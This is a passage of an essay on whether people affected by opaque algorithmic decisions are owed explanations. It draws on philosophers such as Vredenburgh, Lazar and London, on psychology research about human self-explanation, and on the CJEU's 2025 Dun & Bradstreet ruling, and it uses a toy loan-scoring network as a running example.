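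Robodebt's rule can be stated in one sentence, but a neural network may have no such rule. Vredenburgh suggests approximating the network with a simpler model and explaining decisions by that model's rules, which can be informative even if they are only roughly true. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the bank explained the loan network by publishing the linear points table, which usually gives the same result. The applicant (6, 2, 2) has 6 − 4 + 2 = 4 points, which is enough for approval, but the network's score is 0.5, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant would read the published rule, conclude that a clerk had made a mistake, and appeal unsuccessfully.

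General advice about repayment can fail in the same way. People who stay longer in a job may be more likely to repay, but the applicant (2, 1, 0) could never get the loan just by staying longer, because with this income and debt the score never rises above 0.

Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may resist any accurate summary. The right to explanation prohibits such a system if it imposes serious harms or distributes things to which people are entitled, and people have no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. If the system distributes benefits, such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough, as long as all the candidates are about equally well informed. Vredenburgh reads American law as treating credit as an entitlement and requiring lenders to give the main reasons for every refusal. Vredenburgh's argument therefore suggests that a bank should give up a network that nobody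 can summarise accurately. The argument is less demanding where lenders use a variety of models, because an applicant then depends less on understanding any one of them.

### Evidence without an explanation

Perhaps people could defend themselves as well with evidence that something has gone wrong as with an explanation, and such evidence is often easier to provide. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder, never got an explanation from the employers who turned him down. But a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and his father used this information to file a complaint.

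Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people in Behm's position would not have recognised a low test result as possible evidence of discrimination. Similarly, some employers treat job applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant told only that their credit score led to the rejection is unlikely to know this, or to know that credit scores are probably a poor measure of trustworthiness. To object, the applicant needs to know why the employer considers the score relevant. The employer can explain this without being able to follow its model's calculation, as long as it knows that the credit score matters.

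### Why recourse and contestability matter

Recourse, the ability to get a better decision in future, has value beyond the loan itself. Huang and Grote describe two accounts of this value. According to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, people can carry out long-term plans only if society is regular and understandable enough for them to see how to reach their goals. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien appeal to the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives go partly by the real options open to them. On this view, "four more months in the job" may give the applicant (4, 1, 1) such an option, while "€5,000 more income" may not.

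Recourse also depends on the bank keeping its rule for long enough. If the applicant waits four months, the score under the original network rises to exactly 1. But if the bank has retrained the network in the meantime and the weight on h2 has moved from −1.5 to −1.6, the score is only about 0.93 and the bank refuses again, even though the original explanation was correct. Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly argue that courts follow precedent partly so that people can plan around the law, and they think algorithms with comparable power should be predictable too.

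Contestability, the ability to get a past decision revoked, also helps people plan. It makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if a clerical error can take it away and nobody will correct it. Vredenburgh adds that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process is little help to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

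### Could people use the explanations?

Grote and Paulo doubt that explanations of algorithmic decisions help the people who receive them. According to Huang and Grote's summary, Grote and Paulo argue that interpreting such explanations correctly requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which one can't assume laypeople have.

This applies to a table of SHAP values more than to a counterfactual. Huang and Grote cite psychological research finding that children learn, at some point between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how the past could have gone differently. But someone can understand the sentence "with €5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" without seeing whether it reveals a mistake.

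Vredenburgh replies that institutions should provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated parts of its welfare system, some people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator, Vi Simpson, said that people used to call their caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. Experts who saw many cases could also notice patterns that no single claimant can. This is a good reply to Grote and Paulo when there is something for the expert to find out. An expert who asks why a large network gave a claim a score of 0.3 may not learn much more than the claimant did.

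### More than ordinary institutions provide?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) objects that the explanations people want for moral reasons are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. The available explanations may overlook the context or fail to identify what made the difference. Taylor recommends evaluating these systems by their outcomes instead. In *No Right to an Explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that explanations are sometimes important, but that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, infeasible or badly targeted. For most cases, they reject even the popular idea of a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

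Both objections stem from a worry about ordinary institutions. Companies and government departments make many decisions without the transparency that a right to explanation would require, and even good scientific practice may fall short of it. If we accept this elsewhere, it seems odd to demand more transparency when a computer is involved.

Vredenburgh holds people and computers to the same standard. Kafka's court violates the right to an explanation without using algorithms, and so does a welfare office whose staff can't state its rules. Many institutions fall short, which could mean that the standard is too high, but could also mean that they treat people badly. Vredenburgh argues that the burden of meeting the standard is tolerable because several areas of law already require reasons. British guidance on discipline at work, for example, asks employers to have clear rules and to record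 the reasons for what they do.

The reply works well for explanations of rules, but less well for a complete account of one decision, which ordinary institutions hardly ever give and Vredenburgh doesn't ask for. Taylor's alternative also offers individuals more than it may seem to, because correcting a mistake doesn't always require an explanation. An agency could promise anyone who asks a fresh examination by a competent official. The honest person with a score of 0.3 could then clear their name without knowing what produced the score. But a fresh examination doesn't tell refused applicants how to do better next time, and those who don't suspect a mistake won't ask to be re-examined.

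### Power that citizens can check

Reuben Binns bases the demand for an explanation on public reason, the idea that citizens who disagree about religion and morality should govern each other only on grounds that all of them could reasonably accept. As Huang and Grote present this view, rules and decisions must not depend on controversial claims.

Suppose officials at a benefits agency regarded marriage as a sign of good character and so proposed to treat unmarried parents as likely cheats. Other citizens could reasonably reject the claim about marriage, so the agency shouldn't act on it. If a network has learned to give unmarried parents higher scores, nobody has made such a claim, and the agency may not know about the pattern. To satisfy Binns's requirement, the agency would at least have to find out which main factors raise the score and say why using them is acceptable. Comparing scores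 for married and unmarried parents could reveal this pattern, but somebody would still have to defend it.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a later version of the paper quoted above, that someone with power over others threatens their freedom, their equality and their shared control over their society, even when using the power for good ends. The powerful must therefore also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. In governing, that right comes from democratic authorisation.

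Lazar argues that this right depends on whether people can check it. In one example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random. The computer notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. A constable then orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The constable can't prove the appointment, so it is doubtful whether the order gives you any reason to obey. The town has failed to give the constables authority. Lazar concludes that, in general, those who govern must enable any reasonably competent citizen to determine that they are doing so legitimately. They can't do this without explaining how they decide.

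Decision-makers owe these explanations mainly to the political community. If an official without authority makes a decision that is right in substance, the person affected may have no valid complaint, but other citizens do. Those citizens don't need an explanation of every decision, and it may be enough if the agency can explain its decision system when they ask. So Lazar's argument supports a different first premise, that the decision-maker must be able to justify its use of power to the public.

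Much of what Lazar wants explained lies outside the network. An agency can state which legal rules it meant to apply, which data it used, who built the system and who authorised them. In his view, an explanation of Robodebt showed that the government was applying a rule it had no right to apply. He also wants to know whether similar cases get similar decisions and whether an equally good model would have decided differently. The agency can test both by running and retraining the network, without understanding how it calculates its output.

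Lazar's demand that the system decide for the right reasons is harder to meet. If an agency punishes people only for outcomes that are their own fault, a correlation between some input and the outcome isn't enough to justify punishing someone. Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque models to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to a well-tested network, because its success isn't luck, but the community still wouldn't know the reasons for what its officials do in its name.

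Publishing a fraud model could teach people how to cheat. Lazar replies that an agency can explain the model in confidence to the public's elected representatives, as an army should explain its use of AI to those who oversee it. This may satisfy the public's claim to an explanation, but the person under investigation still doesn't get one.

Lazar's argument also applies less strongly to the bank than to the benefits agency. A public agency acts in the citizens' name, whereas an ordinary company only needs their permission to act, so the strict procedural standards may not apply to it. Some companies are in between, such as online platforms that governments rely on to enforce copyright. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No Right to an Explanation* goes further and also rejects, for most cases, rights based on public reason and rights to higher-level explanations. But Lazar defends a duty to the community,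 which could exist even if no individual had a right to anything.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that when nobody can explain individual decisions, the institution should instead publish stable principles about what its system is meant to do, send a short letter with reasons when much is at stake, and offer a second look with a proper response. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for people's belief that power is rightful. These measures may well strengthen that belief, but that would not show that the belief is true. The letter is the hardest of the three to provide, because its reasons should be the ones on which the decision was based.

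### Owing someone proper consideration

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) start instead from the relationship between the decision-maker and the person affected. They argue that decision-makers owe this person duties of consideration in how they handle evidence and how they act on it. The duties concerning evidence involve being accurate, not ignoring available evidence, and not using evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Automated systems sometimes violate these duties, which gives us a weighty reason not to use opaque ones.

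Some of these require an explanation more than others. Test results can show how accurate a network is. The list of inputs shows what the network can't have taken into account, such as an applicant's parental leave if the form doesn't ask about it. But the list doesn't show that an input made any difference. The applicants (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) both score −3, although the second earns twice as much. It's unclear whether the bank considered the second applicant's higher income, because the network used the number in its calculation but the result was the same as if it had not. A conscientious loan officer might also decide that the extra income changes nothing, but could explain why.

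The threshold is evidence of how a bank acts on what it knows. A bank that counts the harm of a mistaken refusal to the applicant when it sets its threshold gives some weight to applicants' interests, and it can prove this without understanding its network. But it weighs everyone's interests equally, whether they want the loan for a holiday or for an operation. Someone who thinks the bank owes each applicant individual attention will object to this even if the bank uses a short points table instead of a network. Explaining the formula would not answer this objection, because the objection is to deciding by a fixed formula.

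Huang and Grote mention an opposing view, Dishaw's, that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. This comes closest to the second premise of the argument. They also count Dishaw among critics who think informed self-advocacy can't support a right to explanation without something more fundamental. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that respect for people's autonomy includes a duty to give them certain information.

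These views differ from Vredenburgh's most clearly when an explanation has no further use. If the applicant (4, 1, 1) will never apply for a loan again, the form contains no errors, and the network used nothing improper, then the applicant has nothing to plan for or appeal against. Vredenburgh's argument then gives the applicant little reason to insist on more than the bank's general rule, but on Dishaw's view, the bank still owes the applicant the reasons for this refusal.

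## Can a good track record justify a decision nobody can explain?

Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work, and few patients feel wronged by this. They gave people aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies moods. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that medicine shouldn't require explainable models either. If careful tests show that a network diagnoses patients more accurately than the alternatives, rejecting it because nobody can explain its results will harm some patients.

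### Tests and theories in medicine

London also thinks explanations in medicine have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed it was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and those people got cancer and died more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was usually a theory about why they should work. London concludes that where people know so little about causes, a test of whether something works deserves more trust than an explanation of why it should.

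Doctors may also be unable to explain how they adjust a treatment for an older patient with several illnesses, because they often rely on associations learned from experience. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

London wants hospitals to use even an accurate model only for tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants trials that compare the model's use with ordinary care. On this view, the pneumonia models were fit for predicting deaths under the usual treatment, but nobody had tested them for deciding whom to send home.

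### Trusting a method without understanding it

Durán and Formanek give this kind of trust a general theory, computational reliabilism. Reliabilists in philosophy hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. Likewise, someone who believes a result because a reliable computer method produced it has a justified belief. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a method is reliable:

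- Tests show that the program computes what it should and that its results match the world.
- The results stay much the same when someone varies the model's assumptions.
- Similar methods have a history of success.
- Experts in the field judge the method sound.

A bank could have all four kinds of evidence for its loan network without anyone understanding h2. But it lacks the second kind for the applicant (4, 1, 1), because an equally accurate network with a different weight on h2 might approve that applicant. So the bank may have good evidence that its method is generally reliable but rather poor evidence that it was right about this applicant.

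The theory justifies beliefs, such as the belief that a borrower will probably default. Durán and Jongsma, who applied it to medical AI in 2021, say that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A doctor may have excellent grounds for believing that a patient has a slow-growing cancer, but the patient may be better off without surgery. A bank that knows an applicant's probability of default still has to decide how much risk to accept.

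### When a good record misleads

Developers usually measure reliability by keeping some past cases out of training and comparing the model's output with the actual outcomes. For a medical test, they report its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%. In a hospital where one patient in ten has the disease, the model flags 90 ill and 90 healthy people out of every 1,000, so half of its warnings are correct. In a general practice where one patient in a hundred has it, the model flags 9 ill and 99 healthy people out of every 1,000, so only one warning in twelve is correct. The reliability of a warning therefore depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity.

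A model can also do well by relying on a shortcut. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli discusses a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues built the network to test LIME, and deliberately trained it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. The network would have had an excellent record on any number of new pictures chosen in the same way.

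Shortcuts arise by accident too. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 on images from elsewhere. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and a model that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would have had an AUC of 0.86.

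Zech and colleagues discovered the problem by testing the network at another hospital, without having to explain any diagnosis. But such a test only works if the new data differ in the feature the network wrongly relies on. For example, testing the wolf classifier on more pictures of wolves in snow would not have revealed that it relied on the snow. Even a rough explanation can help by suggesting what to vary in the next test.

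A good average may also be a poor guide to a particular person's case. A network that is right about 90% of all borrowers might be right about only 60% of those close to the threshold. The applicant (4, 1, 1) would want to know the second figure, but the bank has no repayment records for people with such scores.

### Accurate models and healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that patients benefit from a model's accuracy only if a doctor reads the result, believes it and acts on it sensibly. Experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well. This aversion is more common when the program seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore do more good.

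Suppose doctors are right in 75% of cases on their own. An opaque model is right in 90%, but they follow it only half the time. An interpretable model is right in 86%, and they follow it nine times out of ten. If they are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, they will be right in 82.5% of cases with the opaque model and 84.9% with the interpretable one.

Doctors may also want a program to help them examine an image rather than to give the most accurate verdict. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. One said that such a program "doesn't have to be very accurate". Knowing why the program picked an area could be more useful to them than a few extra points of accuracy.

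London could answer that a prejudice among doctors is a reason to train the doctors. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the preference for interpretable models may be a prejudice, but they think designers should still take it into account if it is common enough to stop hospitals from using a better model. They also deny that it must be a prejudice, because a model's accuracy doesn't show that patients will do better. Nor does its interpretability, and London warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and use it for tasks it has not been validated for. The two sides therefore disagree less than their accusations of "lethal prejudice" suggest, and a trial that gave some doctors the opaque model and others the interpretable one could settle many particular cases.

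Patients may care less about explanations than philosophers do. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. This supports London's view of medicine but does little to justify unexplained decisions in lending or hiring.

### Is a scoring model like a drug?

To test a drug, researchers give it to randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. A test on past records compares a model's predictions with known outcomes, but it doesn't show what happens when people act on the predictions, so it corresponds to an early stage of drug development. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, despite promising earlier results.

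Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, wrote that few of the promising results in AI diagnosis had been clinically validated. Since then there have been large trials, including the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with the help of AI or, as usual, by two radiologists. In the AI group, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. This is much closer to the kind of evidence we have for drugs, although finding more cancers doesn't yet prove that fewer women die.

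A bank could run a similar trial by sending half of its applications to the network and half to its old points table, then comparing default rates and what happens to the people it refuses. Without such a trial, the bank can't justify its network by pointing out that doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works.

Even after a successful trial, a loan refusal would differ from a drug, which patients take for their own benefit and can usually decline. The refusal mainly protects the bank, and the applicant can't decline it. If the trial showed only that the bank lost less money, it would give the applicant (4, 1, 1) no reason to accept the decision. Applicants in general would have a better reason if the trial showed that the bank could lend to more of them at the same default rate.

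### Predicting deaths and allocating organs

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree with London that people can reasonably trust what they don't understand. Scientists still don't fully know how paracetamol works, and people trust it largely because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs. But Babic and colleagues think a reliable model must also be justifiable, meaning that somebody can give acceptable moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

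They compare two models, both loosely based on real ones. The first predicts when individual patients will die, and the second decides who gets scarce donated organs. Explaining the calculation wouldn't solve the main ethical problem in either case. One problem with the first model is whether to give patients such disturbing information at all, and telling them how the model arrived at the date wouldn't make it less disturbing.

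Accuracy figures can't show whether the second model gets organs to the right people. Hospital records show when past patients died, so anyone can check predictions of death against them. The records also show who received a kidney, but not who should have. Suppose a kidney would give a 25-year-old 20 more years of life and a 55-year-old 12 more, but the older patient has waited five years longer. Even a perfect prediction of those gains wouldn't settle whether eight extra years of life matter more than five extra years of waiting.

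In Babic and colleagues' main example, 50 Black patients and 50 white patients are waiting for a kidney. The Black patients are all aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and the white patients are all aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The model ranks every white patient above every Black patient. Tom, who is Black, is 57th and asks why. A SHAP table might show which inputs lowered his place, but not whether they should have. To justify his place, someone would have to discuss how much he needs the kidney, how likely the operation is to succeed, how many good years it would give him compared with the others, and whether his race played any part. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify it.

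They allow that if a coin toss had produced the same queue, one could argue that the procedure was fair despite the result. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would normally be wrong for organs. They also describe an allocation rule that is sensible and transparent, except that it reduces by a tenth the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule would make people trust it less.

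### Can the reasons come afterwards?

Babic and colleagues think that LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons, the ones that moved someone to act, but don't. A justification needs only normative reasons, which count in favour of the act, so it can be given after the decision. They compare this to an American appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and ignores what may have moved the judge.

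The comparison is imperfect because the trial judge has written an opinion and a network hasn't. Babic and colleagues also admit that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals court, so the real cause of a decision is sometimes relevant. And if reasons found afterwards are enough, a bank could offer only what Lazar dismisses as "mere justification".

The best way to test a reason given for a decision is to see whether it fits the whole pattern of decisions. Finding a reason for one refusal is easy, but finding reasons that fit all 100 places in a hospital queue is much harder. If Tom, the patient in 57th place, has a greater need and better prospects than the patient in 40th, then need and prospects can't justify the order, whatever the hospital says about Tom alone. Anyone with the records can check this without understanding the model. But the check is too coarse to settle close cases.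 Moral reasons might show that Tom belongs somewhere in the middle of the queue, though probably not that he should be 57th instead of 56th.

### Do the available explanations ever help?

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME never meet an ethical need. If a network classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check this with a biopsy, and after that nobody needs to know why the network suspected cancer. No such check exists when a network selects the best candidate for a job or rejects someone for a loan. The person hired may do well, but another candidate might have done better, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good.

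In these cases, Robbins thinks people need to examine the considerations behind the decision. But a network may use patterns for which people have no words, and then they can't check whether an explanation of its decision is accurate. Robbins compares explaining such a decision to asking outsiders to guess a hiring committee's reasons from only the applications and the result.

The argument about moles works for positive results. But if the network classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor will probably send the patient home without a biopsy, and nobody will discover a mistake until the cancer has grown. An explanation showing that the network relied on the photograph's lighting could save the patient's life.

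Robbins is right that an attribution can't prove a model free of racial bias, because some combination of harmless-looking inputs may stand in for race. But people can check some explanations. If the bank writes that €5,000 more income would have been enough, an auditor can run the network again with that income. Such a statement meets an ethical need if it reveals that a clerk entered the wrong debt or that the decision depended on race. So "never" is too strong, even if it is fair for many SHAP tables.

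Robbins does see a scientific use for explanations. If an explanation points to a feature of moles that nobody had connected with cancer, researchers can investigate it. This works even if the explanation isn't faithful to the network, because they will test the connection separately.

### People are opaque too

Robbins's comparison assumes that speaking to the hiring committee would help. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, are less confident. They think people who judge whether a borrower will repay or a prisoner will reoffend rely heavily on hunches and first impressions, and often invent their reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". They argue that society applies a double standard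 if it accepts this from people but demands to see the inner workings of a machine.

Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

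In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, they secretly swapped the photographs after the choice and asked the participant to explain it while looking at the rejected face. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

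The effect, called choice blindness, has appeared in other settings, though many of the follow-up studies come from the same research group. In a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas, and noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a survey of moral opinions, 160 people rated a list of statements, the researchers secretly reversed two of them, and 69% of the people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

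These experiments don't measure how often loan officers are wrong about their reasons. Choosing between two jams isn't much like reading an application, and someone who fails to notice a swap may still have known why they made the original choice. Some of the evidence about professionals is also weaker than its fame suggests. Danziger and colleagues found in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after each meal break. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to succeed, tended to come last. Still, the experiments make it hard to maintain that people can simply look inward and report why they made a choice.

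As Young (2022) reports, Bonezzi and colleagues think opaque algorithms worry the public more than opaque judges and doctors do because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

### What else a human reason does

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into the premises that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. Hill rejects the second premise because networks are opaque in a different way from people. Everyone has some experience of how tiredness or favouritism distorts a decision, and can look out for them. Few people would have thought to check whether a network was identifying wolves by the snow. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

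Another reply is that people commit themselves when they give reasons. A loan officer who says "I refused you because you've only been in the job for a year" is reporting a cause, perhaps wrongly. But if the officer approves a similar applicant the next day, colleagues can ask why, and the officer has to point out a difference or admit a mistake. The stated reason can therefore guide later decisions even if it didn't produce the first one.

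Choice blindness experiments give some evidence that defending a choice can change what a person chooses later. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions by Strandberg and colleagues, changes of attitude caused by false feedback were still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them. A SHAP table has no such effect on the network it describes, which will calculate exactly as before even if a bank prints "debt" at the top of a thousand letters.

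Committing to a stated reason makes a person's future decisions more predictable, but it doesn't make that reason the true explanation of the first decision. A refused applicant gains little from knowing that the officer will apply an invented reason consistently from now on. The commitment also works only if somebody compares the officer's decisions. A network is easier to check in this way, because anyone with access can run it on thousands of applications that differ in a single entry, and its outputs aren't affected by fatigue or a wish to make a good impression.

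The bank's managers can also make the commitment themselves. If they tell applicant (4, 1, 1) that the debt was too high for the income, and someone points out that (4, 1, 3) got a loan, they must withdraw the reason, qualify it or change the network. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, defends the ordinary human standard of explanation on similar grounds. It argues that if an agency must explain a computer-assisted decision like any other, the agency remains fully responsible for it and people can question it in ordinary language.

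### Treating the network as if it had beliefs

Zerilli and colleagues do want a right to an explanation, but one given at the level people normally use to explain themselves. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can use the laws of physics, use knowledge of its design, or take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The intentional stance works well for a chess computer. Someone who knows the rules and assumes the computer wants to win can often guess its next move without knowing anything about its circuits.

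Zerilli applies this to a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict reoffending. The network's goal is to assign a risk score, and its "beliefs" include the general patterns it has learned, such as, perhaps, that prisoners over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. If this were its only rule for assigning a high risk, anyone could predict that it would rate an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as low-risk. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs. Such an explanation only has to be short and allow predictions much better than chance, and it should be at least as accurate a guide as the reasons people give for their own decisions.

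The idea works well for the husky network. "It believes that snow means wolf" is short, predicts the network's mistakes and immediately shows that its reason is bad. If a parole network treated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of danger, stating that belief would be enough to begin a challenge.

But the goals add very little to the explanation. Zerilli concedes that the goals of such networks are rather trivial, and that an explanation that didn't mention beliefs would be just as good if it were equally short and predictive. Without the goals and beliefs, the explanation is a short summary that usually predicts the network's output, and such summaries tend to go wrong near the threshold. The linear points table predicts the loan network's decisions much better than chance, but all six of its mistakes about the 72 possible applicants concern people within one point of the network's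 threshold. It is wrong about more than a fifth of the 27 applicants who are that close.

The table can also predict a decision correctly but be wrong about what would change it. It correctly predicts that the bank will refuse (4, 1, 1), but implies that this applicant needs €10,000 more income, when €5,000 would be enough.

In an example Zerilli mentions, a model uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race in the data, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cited race could predict the model's scores quite well, and Zerilli considers such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. It could alert a regulator to a real disparity. But a prisoner who relied on it to contest a score would be claiming that the model used race, which was never one of its inputs.

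Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to look beyond a system's short explanation, for example when the system malfunctions or the explanation doesn't predict its behaviour well. An explanation can also be accurate when nobody can make sense of it. If a network refuses loans because of a correlation that no expert can account for, a correct statement of its "belief" doesn't settle whether the bank should act on that belief.

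## What explanation does the law require?

European judges have decided that in many cases a bank owes refused applicants an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long argued over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of that argument in a case about a phone contract.

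### Ten euros a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-checking company Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from saying more. It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019, a federal court found that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused because it considered the company's duty fulfilled,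 although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

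According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The court suspected that the company had told her something untrue, and asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

### Too little and too much

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The GDPR allows them to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, adds that they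 must also be able to tell how the company used that data.

A company can fail this test by disclosing too much as well as too little. The CJEU ruled out both a complex mathematical formula on its own and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The loan network's formula might be short enough to pass with a few words of commentary, but the 12 billion weights of Gemma-3-12B would not be, even though they describe that model's calculation perfectly. The CJEU also said that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain, so a bank must still explain its decisions even if it chooses a network that nobody can describe briefly and correctly.

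The judgment mentions one kind of explanation that might be good enough. A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation provides. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), the bank could write:

> We used your income, your debts and your time in your current job. We would have approved the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher, your debts about €1,430 lower or your time in the job four months longer, with everything else the same.

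This letter probably meets the CJEU's standard. A letter that mentioned only the income might not, because the applicant couldn't tell that the bank had also used the debt and the time in the job. The CJEU didn't say how many changes a company has to mention or who chooses them. With three inputs the bank can list them all, but with 80 it has to choose some, and it could leave out the ones that embarrass it.

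The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out Vredenburgh's suggestion to explain a network with a simpler model's rules, since the bank doesn't apply those rules.

The CJEU treats errors in the data separately. Another part of the same article lets people see the data a company holds about them, whatever the company says about the logic of its decisions. If a clerk records an applicant's €8,000 debt as €10,000, the applicant can therefore discover the error without understanding the network, much as Huang and Grote recommend.

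### Secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been its trade secrets. Austrian law supported this defence by generally denying people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person gets to see.

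This arrangement also helps people like CK, who couldn't tell whether the company's account was true. The formula and other customers' scores would be of little use to most applicants, but an authority could use them to recalculate a score and compare the result with what the company told the applicant. It could also rerun a neural network to check the bank's letter. This works only if the authority has the staff and skill to do it, and if applicants are suspicious enough to complain. CK needed several rounds of litigation over a €10 contract, and even then the CJEU only interpreted the law and left the dispute to the Austrian court.

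### When a score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet hadn't refused CK anything, since the phone operator made the contracts. It still had to give an explanation because of an earlier CJEU judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks with scores for how likely a person is to repay.

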